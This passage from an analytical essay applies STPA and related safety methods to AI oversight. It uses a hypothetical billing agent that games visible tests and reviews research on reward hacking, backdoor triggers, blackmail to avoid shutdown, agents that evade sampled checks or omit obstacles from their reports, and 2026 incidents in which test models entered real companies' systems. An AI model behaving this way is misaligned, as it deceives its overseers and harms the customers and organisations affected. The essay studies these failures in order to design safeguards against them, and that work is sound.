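Barrett and colleagues have developed the most detailed version of the approach based on overseers' beliefs. Their December 2025 paper includes a table of ways people can lose control of a system that contains AI, and other analysts can use its rows as prompts in STPA's fourth step. They consider only human controllers and only the system in operation. They leave out design and training, interactions between AI agents, and people who deliberately undermine the controls.

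Each row of the table goes from an effect back to a cause. It starts with the hazard and the control action, then gives how the action goes wrong, the type of cause and a short description, and ends with the characteristic of AI behind it, such as deception or agency. Barrett and colleagues expect people who work on AI governance to be interested in reading the rows in reverse, to see what each characteristic can lead to.

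They apply the handbook's three algorithm flaws to the human controller. Their examples include missing or outdated safety rules, officials who relax the rules after a lucky run without accidents, and overseers too slow to keep up with the AI. They also describe organisations that depend so heavily on an AI system that they won't switch it off when they should. The lead who knowingly keeps giving the billing agent hard changes fits that description.

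Misalignment appears mostly under the controller's process model, as something the overseer is wrong about. Barrett and colleagues describe three such scenarios in general terms. The table below adds a billing example and a possible check for each.

| What the overseer doesn't know | Billing example | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The developers wanted X, but training rewarded X′, and tests don't distinguish the two | Training rewarded code that passes visible tests (X′) instead of code that bills correctly (X) | Calculate bills for customers who are not in the visible tests |
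| The model learned to pursue a different goal, Y, but looks aligned on the test cases | Training rewarded correct bills, but the agent learned to preserve old pricing rules, which were always right in its training examples | Assign changes in which the old rules are wrong |
| The model recognises tests and behaves well only then | The agent writes sound code whenever it detects a trial | Check a sample of its ordinary work without notice |

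The distinctions matter because different causes call for different checks. Testing the billing agent on bills for customers it hasn't seen would expose its habit, but a similar test would reveal little about a model that can tell when it is being tested. The summary table loses some of this detail. One row describes an AI whose goals differ from those its designers intended and attributes this to "outer misalignment", the paper's term for a wrongly specified reward. The description fits a wrongly learned goal equally well, so an analyst who used the row as a prompt wouldn't know which check to order.

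Barrett and colleagues apply their framework to an invented intelligence agency, whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags possible bomb threats. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. In one scenario, the agent learned in training to value privacy so highly that it doesn't flag a threat if doing so would identify the people involved. In another, the agent can predict which conversations the overseers will sample and follows its instructions only in those.

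They report that the framework was straightforward to apply. But they could give an invented agent whatever disposition a row needed, so the exercise shows only that the table can record such dispositions, not that an analyst would find one in a real model. They did not compare their framework with one built on another method, and they don't claim it is the best available.

They include misalignment in the table but state that the framework does not attempt to address alignment, because it takes the AI system as given and covers how people might lose control of it. A hospital could similarly list "the patient has an allergy that the doctor doesn't know about" as a cause of harmful prescriptions. That entry is a good reason to make doctors ask about allergies, but it doesn't identify the patients who have one or cure them.

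Similarly, the table can prompt a company to test its agent, but it doesn't show which disposition the agent has or how to remove it. Barrett and colleagues think more direct ways of examining a model, such as tests for deception and *interpretability* (the study of what happens inside a network), are better suited to development than to operation. Much of the evidence an analyst would need to fill in these rows for a particular model therefore comes from development, which their analysis leaves out.

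### "Other goals" and "model misaligned"

An analyst could finish the fourth step by writing, "The agent marks a change complete when required behaviour is missing because it has goals other than the company's." An FMEA of the same company could have a row with "model misaligned" as the failure mode and wrong charges as the effect. Swapping "it has goals other than the company's" with "model misaligned" would not change the safeguards that either document leads to. The goals explanation would fit every other entry in the agent's table of unsafe actions equally well, from skipping the tests to withdrawing a correct change, so it gives the company no reason to look at hard changes or visible tests.

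Leveson and Thomas warn against this kind of entry. They call it the most common mistake in the fourth step to list single causes instead of scenarios, and say that doing so essentially reduces the analysis to an FMEA. A full scenario for the billing agent connects the causes:

The request includes a refund rule. The visible tests check three customers, none of whom is due a refund. Training rewarded passing visible tests, so the agent writes code that recognises the three customers, then marks the change complete. The reviewer sees that the tests passed and approves the change, and nobody compares the new charges with what real customers owe.

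The company can see from this version where to intervene. It could hide the tests, tell reviewers what to look for, or have the accountant check real bills. STPA does better than FMEA here, because an FMEA row has space for a cause and an effect but no obvious place for the reviewer's misreading or the lead's missing feedback. But the clause about what training rewarded came from somebody's knowledge of such agents, not from STPA's four steps. The same knowledge was enough to correct the cause and the detection rating in the company's FMEA.

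STPA still has one advantage here. The analyst has to explain why a working agent with correct information would do such a thing, whereas in the original FMEA row the analyst could presume ordinary mistakes and move on. The company can also turn the question into an experiment by giving the agent 100 hard changes with the tests visible, giving the same 100 to a fresh copy with the tests hidden, and asking the accountant to check the resulting bills in both cases.

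Being able to read the tests should help an honest agent, or at worst make no difference. If 20 changes are wrong with the tests visible and only 8 with them hidden, a lack of information can't be the reason, because the agent did worse when it had more. The company would have evidence of a disposition in its own agent, even if nobody there knew the term "reward hacking". Somebody would still have to think of hiding the tests, but they might get the idea from Thomas's list of causes, which includes other inputs that outweigh the correct one. Here the obvious candidate is the test results.

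## Extending the analysis to training

The billing company's control structure begins with a finished agent and leaves out the developer that trained it. An analyst can add the developer, since training also has controllers, actions and feedback. The four steps of STPA apply to training with few changes.

### Training as a control loop

A training program adjusts the weights, and developers decide what it works with and what happens to the result.

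| Controller | Controls | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training run | Choose the tasks, write the reward, stop the run | Average scores, evaluations of trial versions |
| Developers | Versions in use | Release, restrict or withdraw a version | Evaluations, customers' complaints |
| Training program | Weights | Updates the weights | Loss on the latest batch of tasks |

The *loss* is the measure of error that gradient descent lowers. For a coding agent that earns rewards, it falls as the average reward rises. The training program has a single action, the update:

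$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the step size, a small number the developers choose. The gradient $\nabla L$ is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2, and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48.

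Developers therefore influence the weights only through the tasks, the reward and a few settings. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) treats developers as controllers who choose the data and the design of the network but do not control, and sometimes do not understand, what it learns. A pilot who sets an autopilot to 10,000 metres can check the altimeter, but a developer who wants honest work can only set a reward and look at a score that may not reflect honesty.

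### Two policies with the same loss

The loss is an average over the training tasks:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a training task, $f_w(x_i)$ is what a model with weights $w$ does with it, and $\ell$ is the penalty for doing that. Nothing else enters the formula. If two models behave identically on all $n$ tasks, they have the same loss, however differently they behave elsewhere.

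Suppose the developer hears about the billing agent's cheating and retrains it on 1,000 tasks with the tests hidden. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, and the retrained agent might end up with either of two:

| Situation | In the retraining? | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy change, tests hidden | Yes | Does the job | Does the job |
| Hard change, tests hidden | Yes | Does the job | Does the job |
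| Easy change, tests readable | No | Does the job | Does the job |
| Hard change, tests readable | No | Does the job | Writes code to fit the tests one time in five |

Both policies produce the same code on all 1,000 tasks. If 50 of the programs fail because of unintentional mistakes, the loss is 0.05 under either policy. But the billing company lets its agent read the tests and gives it 500 hard changes a year. Under policy B the agent writes 100 of them to fit the tests, as it did before the retraining, and under policy A it writes none. Because the loss is the same, the developer could reasonably conclude in either case that the repair had worked.

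Control engineers call a state *unobservable* if the available measurements can't distinguish it from another. Adding even a million tasks with hidden tests would not make this difference observable, but adding a few dozen hard tasks with tests the model can read probably would, if the developer scored the code on customers who do not appear in those tests.

Having the same loss does not make the two policies equally likely. Different weights can give the same outputs but have different gradients, and the result of training also depends on the initial weights, the order of the tasks and what the model learned earlier. An agent that already has the habit starts close to policy B. Retraining might weaken the habit as a side effect of other changes, or might not affect it. The formula doesn't determine which will happen, so the experiment is needed to find out.

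### Unsafe actions for the developers

An analyst can describe the developers' unsafe actions by the same rules as the agent's, for example "the developers reward test passes when the tests do not cover the requirement". The table lists this action and four others, each with the feedback that would reveal the problem.

| Developers' action | Context that makes it unsafe | Feedback that would reveal it |
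|---|---|---|
| Reward test passes | The tests do not cover the requirement | Results for customers outside the tests |
| Leave tasks with readable tests out of the retraining | Customers will let the agent read their tests | The same tasks with tests hidden and readable |
| Train on the tasks that measure cheating | No other measure of cheating exists | A separate set of tasks that nobody trains on |
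| Stop the retraining | The score has recovered but the agent still cheats elsewhere | Tests in unfamiliar kinds of work |
| Release a new version | Nobody has tried it with the tools customers will give it | A trial with those tools |

An analyst can write the top row by comparing the tests with the requirement, without any theory of what a model will learn from the tests. This is an advantage over starting from the finished agent, where the analyst had to guess at the training. The vendor has both the tests and the requirement, but the billing company may have neither.

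For decisions about release, Carlucci and colleagues propose the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. If they don't, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. As worded, this constraint covers what a model can do. A new billing agent that has the same abilities but cheats more often would satisfy it, so the analyst needs another constraint on how often the agent cheats.

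*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) cites studies in which researchers found that STPA was potentially useful but too slow for rapid development, and that developers often lacked the expertise to use it. To save time, a developer that retrains every few weeks could keep the table and revisit a row only when the tasks, the reward or the customers' tools have changed.

### Earlier attempts

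Rismani and her co-authors analysed three real projects: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an insulin pump that learns each patient's doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams, most of them with people or teams as the controllers. The unsafe actions they identified included malfunctions, poor design decisions and failures of communication, such as a team receiving the wrong safety requirements or having no time to meet them before launch. A common cause was missing feedback between teams. Model developers often work with data that another group collected earlier, and have no way to ask that group questions.

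The project on premature babies is the most instructive. Its model is meant to predict late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, before a clinician suspects it. Rismani and colleagues list it as unsafe to choose input variables that already contain information about clinicians' suspicions. An order for a blood test could be one such variable. A model could score well on past records by detecting that doctors were already worried, but it would be of little use before then. The analysts found this real example of the problem of the two policies by examining a decision about data, without needing to look inside the model. Medical statisticians know this kind of leak well, so the analysts may have had it in mind already.

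Their treatment of the insulin pump is less convincing. They describe the reward model as the learning agent's control algorithm, which would be right for an agent that works out the expected reward of each dose before choosing one. But in many trained agents, the reward only affects how the weights change during training and plays no part in later decisions. The billing agent is one of them, so an analyst can't enter its training reward as its control algorithm.

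*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduced DeepSTPA, a method based on the premise that the root causes of a failure can lie in the data, the training or the design of the network, where observing failures in use will not reveal them. The analyst draws a control loop for each stage of development, then breaks the model down into its layers, the successive rounds of calculation between input and output. One of the case studies is an automatic emergency brake that uses reinforcement learning. The loops for each stage should be easy to apply to a language model. The breakdown into layers is more doubtful, because engineers know what sort of calculation each layer performs, but a habit such as writing to the tests need not be located in any one of them.

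An analyst doesn't need STPA to examine how a model was developed. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to the development of image generators, beginning with how developers process the training data. Elif Ayvali's essay *Beyond Alignment* (2025) looked to safety-critical industries for lessons on developing AI. An FMEA of the billing agent's development could include a row in which the failure is a reward that counts only test passes and the effect is an agent that tailors its work to the tests. STPA adds the feedback column, which makes the analyst ask how anyone would find out that the agent was doing this.

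### How far trained tendencies spread

So far the unsafe actions have had fairly predictable results, such as when rewarding an agent for passing tests teaches it to write to them. But in several experiments since 2025, training has changed behaviour well outside the trained tasks.

Betley and colleagues, whose GPT-4o gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, also trained a model on the same code but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned. In another variant, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The broader misalignment then appeared only with the trigger, so testers who didn't know the phrase would have found almost none of it.

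Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) obtained larger effects without training on code in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a very small model with half a billion weights.

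Developers reward hacks by accident much more often than they train models on bad medical advice. Anthropic tested the effects of rewarding hacks in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending the test program early with a code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew were open to such tricks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When they asked it to help write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

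For the billing company, this result suggests that an agent that writes code just to pass tests may also have other habits unrelated to tests. It does not show that the company's agent has them. The experimenters chose tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating and supplied the tricks in advance, which made both the cheating and its consequences more likely than in a typical training run.

### How far repairs spread

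Developers also need to know whether a correction extends beyond the cases they train on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal or avoid a shutdown by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 acted wrongly in 22% of trials, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

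The researchers first trained the model on similar dilemmas, using about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one) and leaving out any in which the assistant misbehaved. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When they instead used answers in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with 85 million tokens. Training on transcripts in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice worked equally well with just 3 million tokens.

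The quality of that advice mattered a great deal. In the last stage of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. When the experimenters skipped this stage, the misalignment rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

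The direct approach improved scores on the dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues found no improvement on separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included these dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This is strong evidence that the problem of policies A and B arises in practice.

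Most of these experiments used two of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also say they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it, so the billing agent's developer would still need to change the reward even after using the 3 million tokens.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic still commonly generalised poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Other evidence is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked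 on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measured, and their agents worked against several benchmarks at once, which leaves fewer ways to improve the score without improving the behaviour. Their approach is useful to a developer who knows about the cheating and can measure it in several settings, but much less useful to one who hasn't yet noticed it.

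### What an STPA of training could have predicted

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail: safety training had accidentally encouraged it, other training had produced it as a side effect, or safety training had left a gap. They now mostly blame the gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools, though people would also use the model as an agent that acts through tools.

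A competent analyst could have found this gap in advance. "The developers release the model for work with tools when its safety training has covered only chat" is an ordinary entry for the third step of STPA, and the test for it is obvious. But the analyst would have had no particular reason to expect blackmail. STPA would also have allowed all three explanations, and researchers needed experiments to choose between them.

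Anthropic's reward hacking study gives a similar result. An analyst would have noted that the model was rewarded for passing tests it could cheat on, and would have predicted the cheating. But nothing in a control structure connects that cheating with sabotaging a detector.

The insecure code is the hardest case for STPA. A control diagram of the training run would look the same whether the users in the examples said they wanted the code for a class or gave no reason, because the controllers, actions and feedback are identical. The model's answers are identical too, but only the run in which users gave no reason produces broad misalignment. An analyst could add the wording of the requests to a context table as a condition, but would need some reason to think it mattered.

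STPA might even lead to the wrong recommendation. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the eventual misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't come to see itself as a rule-breaker. Most analysts would have listed "the developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable" as an unsafe action, and they would have been right about the cheating itself but badly wrong about its effect on the model's other behavior.

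An STPA of training is therefore much better at finding missing feedback than at predicting what a model will learn without it. Finding the gaps is still useful, because developers can then test the situations nobody has tested. Predicting the disposition requires knowledge of how training changes models. Lindsey says his team studies the insides of models partly to anticipate how training will shape alignment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If the method holds up, developers who decide to measure cheating could also use it to track why cheating is increasing during training, which the training loop does not currently measure.

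### Changing the instructions

A company that buys its agent can't retrain it, but it can change the agent's instructions. In a recent example, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the safety report on OpenAI's two latest models, relays the finding that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For instance, an agent might not mention that it never found a file it needed. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) devotes a page to this behaviour, which it calls "Blocker Deception".

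According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. In STPA's terms, the instructions change a control action but not the controlled process. The billing company's engineering lead could add similar instructions right away, telling the agent to report any requirement it has not met and never to write code for particular test customers. The accountant's check on real bills would show within a few weeks whether they helped.

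The instruction does not change the model's weights, so the company loses the improvement if somebody later cuts the instruction to shorten the prompt and save money. The engineering lead should therefore record it as a safety constraint and note which behaviour it suppresses. Otherwise a colleague could mistake it for ordinary advice and delete it.

Developers can make such an instruction more permanent through training. Kutasov and colleagues obtained their better answers by adding instructions about ethics and openness to the prompt, then removed those instructions before training on the answers. The model learned to respond as if it had received them. The billing agent's developer could try this with "report any requirement you have not met", but would then have to check hard changes with readable tests, because the training loss would not show whether the agent had learned to report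 unmet requirements in those cases.

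## When the model reacts to those who control it

The billing agent writes code to fit the visible tests, but it doesn't consider who will check its work. Suppose the company switches to a newer version that does consider this. Based on its STPA, the company also has an accountant check 1,000 of the year's 10,000 changes against real bills and report the results to the engineering lead.

If the agent writes 100 bad changes a year regardless of the checks, the accountant's sample should contain about 10 of them, and the lead can multiply by ten to estimate the total. If the agent cheats only where it expects no check, and usually guesses right, the sample will contain almost none of the bad changes. The lead will conclude that the problem has gone away, although the agent is still writing 100 bad changes a year.

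The fault tree gave a wrong figure because its analyst treated the tests' miss rate as independent of the agent's reason for writing bad code. The lead is making a similar mistake by treating the cheating as independent of the checking. STPA doesn't multiply probabilities, so it can't go wrong in quite the same way, but the feedback recommended in the STPA analysis is accurate only if the agent doesn't react to being checked.

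### Acting back on the hierarchy

Oliver Sourbut, who has modelled loss-of-control risks for the UK government's AI Security Institute and now works at the Future of Life Foundation, made a more general version of this point in 2026. He adapts one of Leveson's control diagrams to AI, with regulators, courts and insurers overseeing the AI companies, whose leaders oversee both research and the monitoring of models in use. Research and monitoring in turn shape and control the agent. Unlike a reactor in a chemical plant, which has no influence over its inspectors, a capable agent could in principle influence any level of this hierarchy, either because somebody told it to or because it has a misaligned objective.

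The levels can also weaken without any model intending it. If AI takes over more of a developer's research, for example, fewer employees can notice a problem and report it. Sourbut expects most losses of control to unfold gradually, with a breach at one level making the next breach easier. He also thinks AI could strengthen the hierarchy, for instance by helping slow-moving regulators keep up.

His argument is about what is possible, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is. How much of it applies depends on the agent's abilities and access. The billing agent has four permitted actions and no obvious way to influence a court, but it writes the descriptions that the reviewer reads and the progress reports that the lead reads. An ordinary control diagram shows both as upward arrows labelled "feedback", a label that suggests information about the agent's work rather than an attempt to influence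 the reader.

### Intended and unintended causes

Leveson argues that analysts can often ignore bad intentions. One of her examples is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The control system commanded the centrifuges to speed up when they were already at their maximum speed, because its information about their speed was wrong. A broken sensor could have caused the same error. In either case, a mechanical speed limiter would have prevented the damage.

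William Young and Leveson built a security extension, STPA-Sec, on this idea. Its first three steps are the same as in ordinary STPA, but in the fourth the analyst also considers deliberate acts as possible causes. In Leveson and Thomas's handbook, the analyst also asks, for each part of the control loop, whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw in the control algorithm, tampered with the feedback or the command, or interfered with the controlled process. On an airliner, a wheel-speed reading might be too low because the sensor failed or because an attacker faked the signal.

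Leveson is right about controls like the limiter, which work the same way whatever caused the command. But the accountant's sample is reliable when bad changes are scattered among the good ones, and much less reliable when the agent puts them where it expects no check. Intent therefore matters whenever a safeguard relies on sampling or on what the agent reports about itself.

The handbook's question is also about an outsider who has to break into a loop whose own parts are not trying to deceive anyone. Engineers can make that harder, for example by having the brake computer verify where its signals come from. The billing agent doesn't need to break in, because the company has asked it to describe its changes. A misleading description would still come from the proper sender through the proper channel, so verifying its origin would not reveal the problem.

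An analyst can treat the agent itself as the adversary, and probably should if the agent is capable. But security analysts normally work from some idea of what an attacker wants, and the company doesn't know what the agent wants. The analysis may also go out of date quickly, since an agent that takes account of its overseers may behave differently once they add a safeguard. The analyst would have to repeat it after every change to the controls.

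### The model as a second controller

Another option is to draw the agent as a controller of the people above it. STPA allows this because Leveson and Thomas say that a process model can include beliefs about other controllers. They mean beliefs used for coordination, such as a pilot's beliefs about what the autopilot will do next. Barrett and colleagues apply the idea to oversight, noting that an AI in the controlled process may have its own model of the human controller. They cite the term "control inversion" for cases where the AI ends up controlling the humans.

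In the billing analysis, the agent's description of a change then becomes an action that affects the reviewer. One unsafe action would be "the agent gives a description that omits an unmet requirement when the reviewer relies on the description". The analyst next asks what the agent might believe about the reviewer. If it believes the reviewer already knows about the requirement, a clearer instruction should help. But if training rewarded the agent for reviewers' approval, it may have learned that they approve more readily when a description mentions no problems, and an instruction may not be enough to change that. The company could have reviewers work from the customer's request instead of the agent's description.

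This improves on treating the description only as feedback, because the analyst has to consider how the description affects the reader. It doesn't establish that the agent is hostile. In one scenario from Barrett and colleagues, an AI understands the system's intended objectives better than its controller does, and disregards a command because obeying would break a safety constraint. A diagram would show the same ignored command if the AI were pursuing a goal of its own.

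The weakness of this approach is that the analyst has to guess what goes in the new box. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) draws on the good regulator theorem, which holds that every effective regulator of a system must be a model of that system. For an agent that reacts to its overseers, the lead's model would have to include what the agent believes about the lead. That may include what the agent thinks the lead believes about the agent, and so on. An STPA analyst can write down each of these beliefs, but the method has no procedure for predicting how two controllers will behave when each adjusts to the other. Game theory has such procedures, but to use them the analyst needs to know what each side wants.

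### Everyday variation

A model can also influence its overseers without having any beliefs about them. The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) is better than STPA at showing how. The analyst describes an organisation's work as a set of functions, maps how the output of each one affects the others, and asks what happens when several of them are at the poorer end of their normal range together. No function has to fail. Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM alongside STPA to a developer's internal coding agent. They used six functions, including writing code, reviewing it and setting the rules for everyone else, and found four patterns:

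- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, so even careful ones tend to confirm what the agent says it did instead of judging the code independently.
- The agent's code, tests and documents gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work, so any bias it has gets into the checks.
- Permissions, alert settings and review rules all respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster, and so the safeguards weaken together.
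- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring is still set up for the old one.

The first two matter most for the billing company, since the agent there could weaken the reviewer's judgement just by doing its job and explaining it well. A fault tree with a fixed catch rate for the reviewer would not show this, and an STPA might not either, because every control in the diagram would still be in place. But the patterns are hypotheses. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only published documents to study. They also had to set aside the method's assumption that technology varies little, which is false of an AI agent.

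They concede a more serious limit, which is that FRAM assumes work varies because everyone involved is coping as well as they can with awkward circumstances, and not because something is trying to defeat the safeguards. None of their four patterns requires the model to act strategically. If a model were adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring, the assumption would be false, and FRAM would be little help in predicting what happened next.

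### Requisite variety

Some writers argue that no method will let people control a sufficiently capable AI system. They cite W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, a principle from cybernetics (the study of control and communication) that relates the number of disturbances a controller faces to the number of responses it has.

Suppose a current pushes a boat off course by 0 to 7 metres, in whole metres, and the pilot can steer back by either 0 or 4 metres. The pilot's best policy is to steer back 4 metres when the drift is 4 metres or more, and 0 metres otherwise. The boat then ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres off course. No policy can leave fewer than four outcomes, because with eight disturbances and two responses, the pilot has to use the same response for at least four disturbances, and those four will end differently.

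The last step is valid only if the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. Steering meets this condition, because moving two boats back by 4 metres leaves them as far apart as before. An anchor would not meet it, because if the pilot could drop one before the current took hold, that single response would prevent all eight drifts.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form:

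$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K.$$

Here $V(D)$, $V(R)$ and $V(E)$ are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. If each variety is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, the variety of the boat's outcomes is at least 3 − 1 = 2, which means at least $2^2 = 4$ outcomes. $K$ stands for *buffering*, which reduces variety before the controller acts. A deeper keel that turned the eight drifts into four would make $K$ equal to 1 and lower the minimum to two outcomes.

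Many people cite a stronger version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version because it leaves out buffering. A bacterium, for example, copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law "a limited tautology". He warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good ways to control a system.

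His warning applies to *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents. It argues that agents' variety grows with their number, tools and autonomy, while human variety is fixed, so that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". The formula it gives for the law is

$$H(O) \ge H(A) - H(A \mid O),$$

where $H(A)$ is the *entropy* of the agents' behaviour, a measure of how unpredictable it is, $H(O)$ is the variety of the oversight system, and $H(A \mid O)$ is the unpredictability that remains in $A$ once $O$ is known. But if $H(O)$ is an entropy too, this is true of any two quantities, because knowing $O$ can never remove more uncertainty than $O$ contains. Even a reviewer who approved everything would satisfy it, with zero on both sides. A formula that no overseer can violate can't show that human overseers fail.

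*The CASE Framework* also requires human variety, multiplied by the gain from supporting tools, to match the agents' variety at peak load. Overseers can fall short of this requirement, but this is the stronger version, which ignores buffering. It is still sensible to filter and summarise what overseers see, reduce what agents can do, and have each team supervise its own agents, as the paper advises.

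The law is therefore less discouraging than it sounds for a controller weaker than the thing it controls, because it concerns the number of responses available to the controller, not the controller's intelligence. The billing company's reviewer has only two responses, approving a change or sending it back, but sending a change back keeps it out of the live system whatever is wrong with it. That works like the anchor. However, the reviewer has no reliable way to tell which changes are bad, and sending everything back would prevent new errors only by preventing all new work. The company can also reduce the number of possible disturbances by restricting the agent's tools.

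A disturbance that reacts to the controller is a harder problem. If all eight drifts are equally likely, the boat ends up 3 metres off course a quarter of the time, but if something chose the drift to do the most damage, the boat would end up there every time. The law gives the same minimum of four outcomes in both cases. Averages from ordinary conditions, like the catch rates in the billing company's fault tree, don't predict what happens in the second case. STPA suits that case better because it assumes the worst conditions, provided the analyst has thought of them.

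### A chief executive and a company

Barrett and colleagues reply to doubts about controlling a superior intelligence by pointing to companies. A chief executive works through layers of managers to control thousands of people who together know and can do far more than any one person. Analysts have already applied STPA to such organisations.

The comparison does show that a controller doesn't need to understand everything it controls. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise defines an entity as in control if it can set goals and achieve them. No one can actively control every component all the time, so anyone in charge of a large system delegates some control. The billing company's engineering lead, for example, can be in control of the billing without reading every line of code.

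Barrett and colleagues' caution about AI's speed, optimisation and deception applies here too, and they admit that controlling a superintelligent AI is a different challenge from controlling a human organisation. Speed alone could undermine the comparison. They note that a controller too slow to react to a complex AI system has to predict its behaviour instead, and may do so badly. Employees also differ from one another in their aims and loyalties, so a dishonest manager has to worry that a colleague will go to the auditors. If the company filled every post with copies of one model, the organisation chart might look the same, but the copies would all share any bad disposition, and perhaps none of them would object.

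An effective control structure may also be impossible for some very advanced AI. Barrett and colleagues argue that the modelling would still be useful, because it could help designers understand that the system they are considering is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. They leave open whether their framework applies to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area, and say there can be no evidence on that yet.

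STPA has no test for whether a system can be controlled. An analyst who can't find an adequate control may have overlooked one. It is more dangerous to find a control for every unsafe action while relying on feedback that the model can influence, because the finished analysis looks complete. Uncontrollability is easier to identify and act on for a particular task than for a whole system. For example, if nobody at the billing company can tell whether a change to the refund rules is correct before customers are charged, the lead can have a programmer handle refunds instead of the agent.

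## Checking the methods against the 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, AI companies had to explain events caused partly by a faulty setup and partly by a model's learned tendency. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives enough detail to apply an FMEA, a fault tree and an STPA control structure to the same events.

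### The incidents

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the test environments, knew this. The tests were meant to measure what the models could do, so the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released products.

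| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it took the outside systems for | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made the target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the text | A real company included in the exercise | The outside system stopped responding |
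| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan needed a public service | A simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down after 24 hours | A simulation, until near the end | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Opus 4.7 downloaded and altered real users' records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its exercise or tried to hide what it did.

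Meta and Google had similar incidents. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, in tests that Irregular ran. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), Google said the model stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

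### How CAST works

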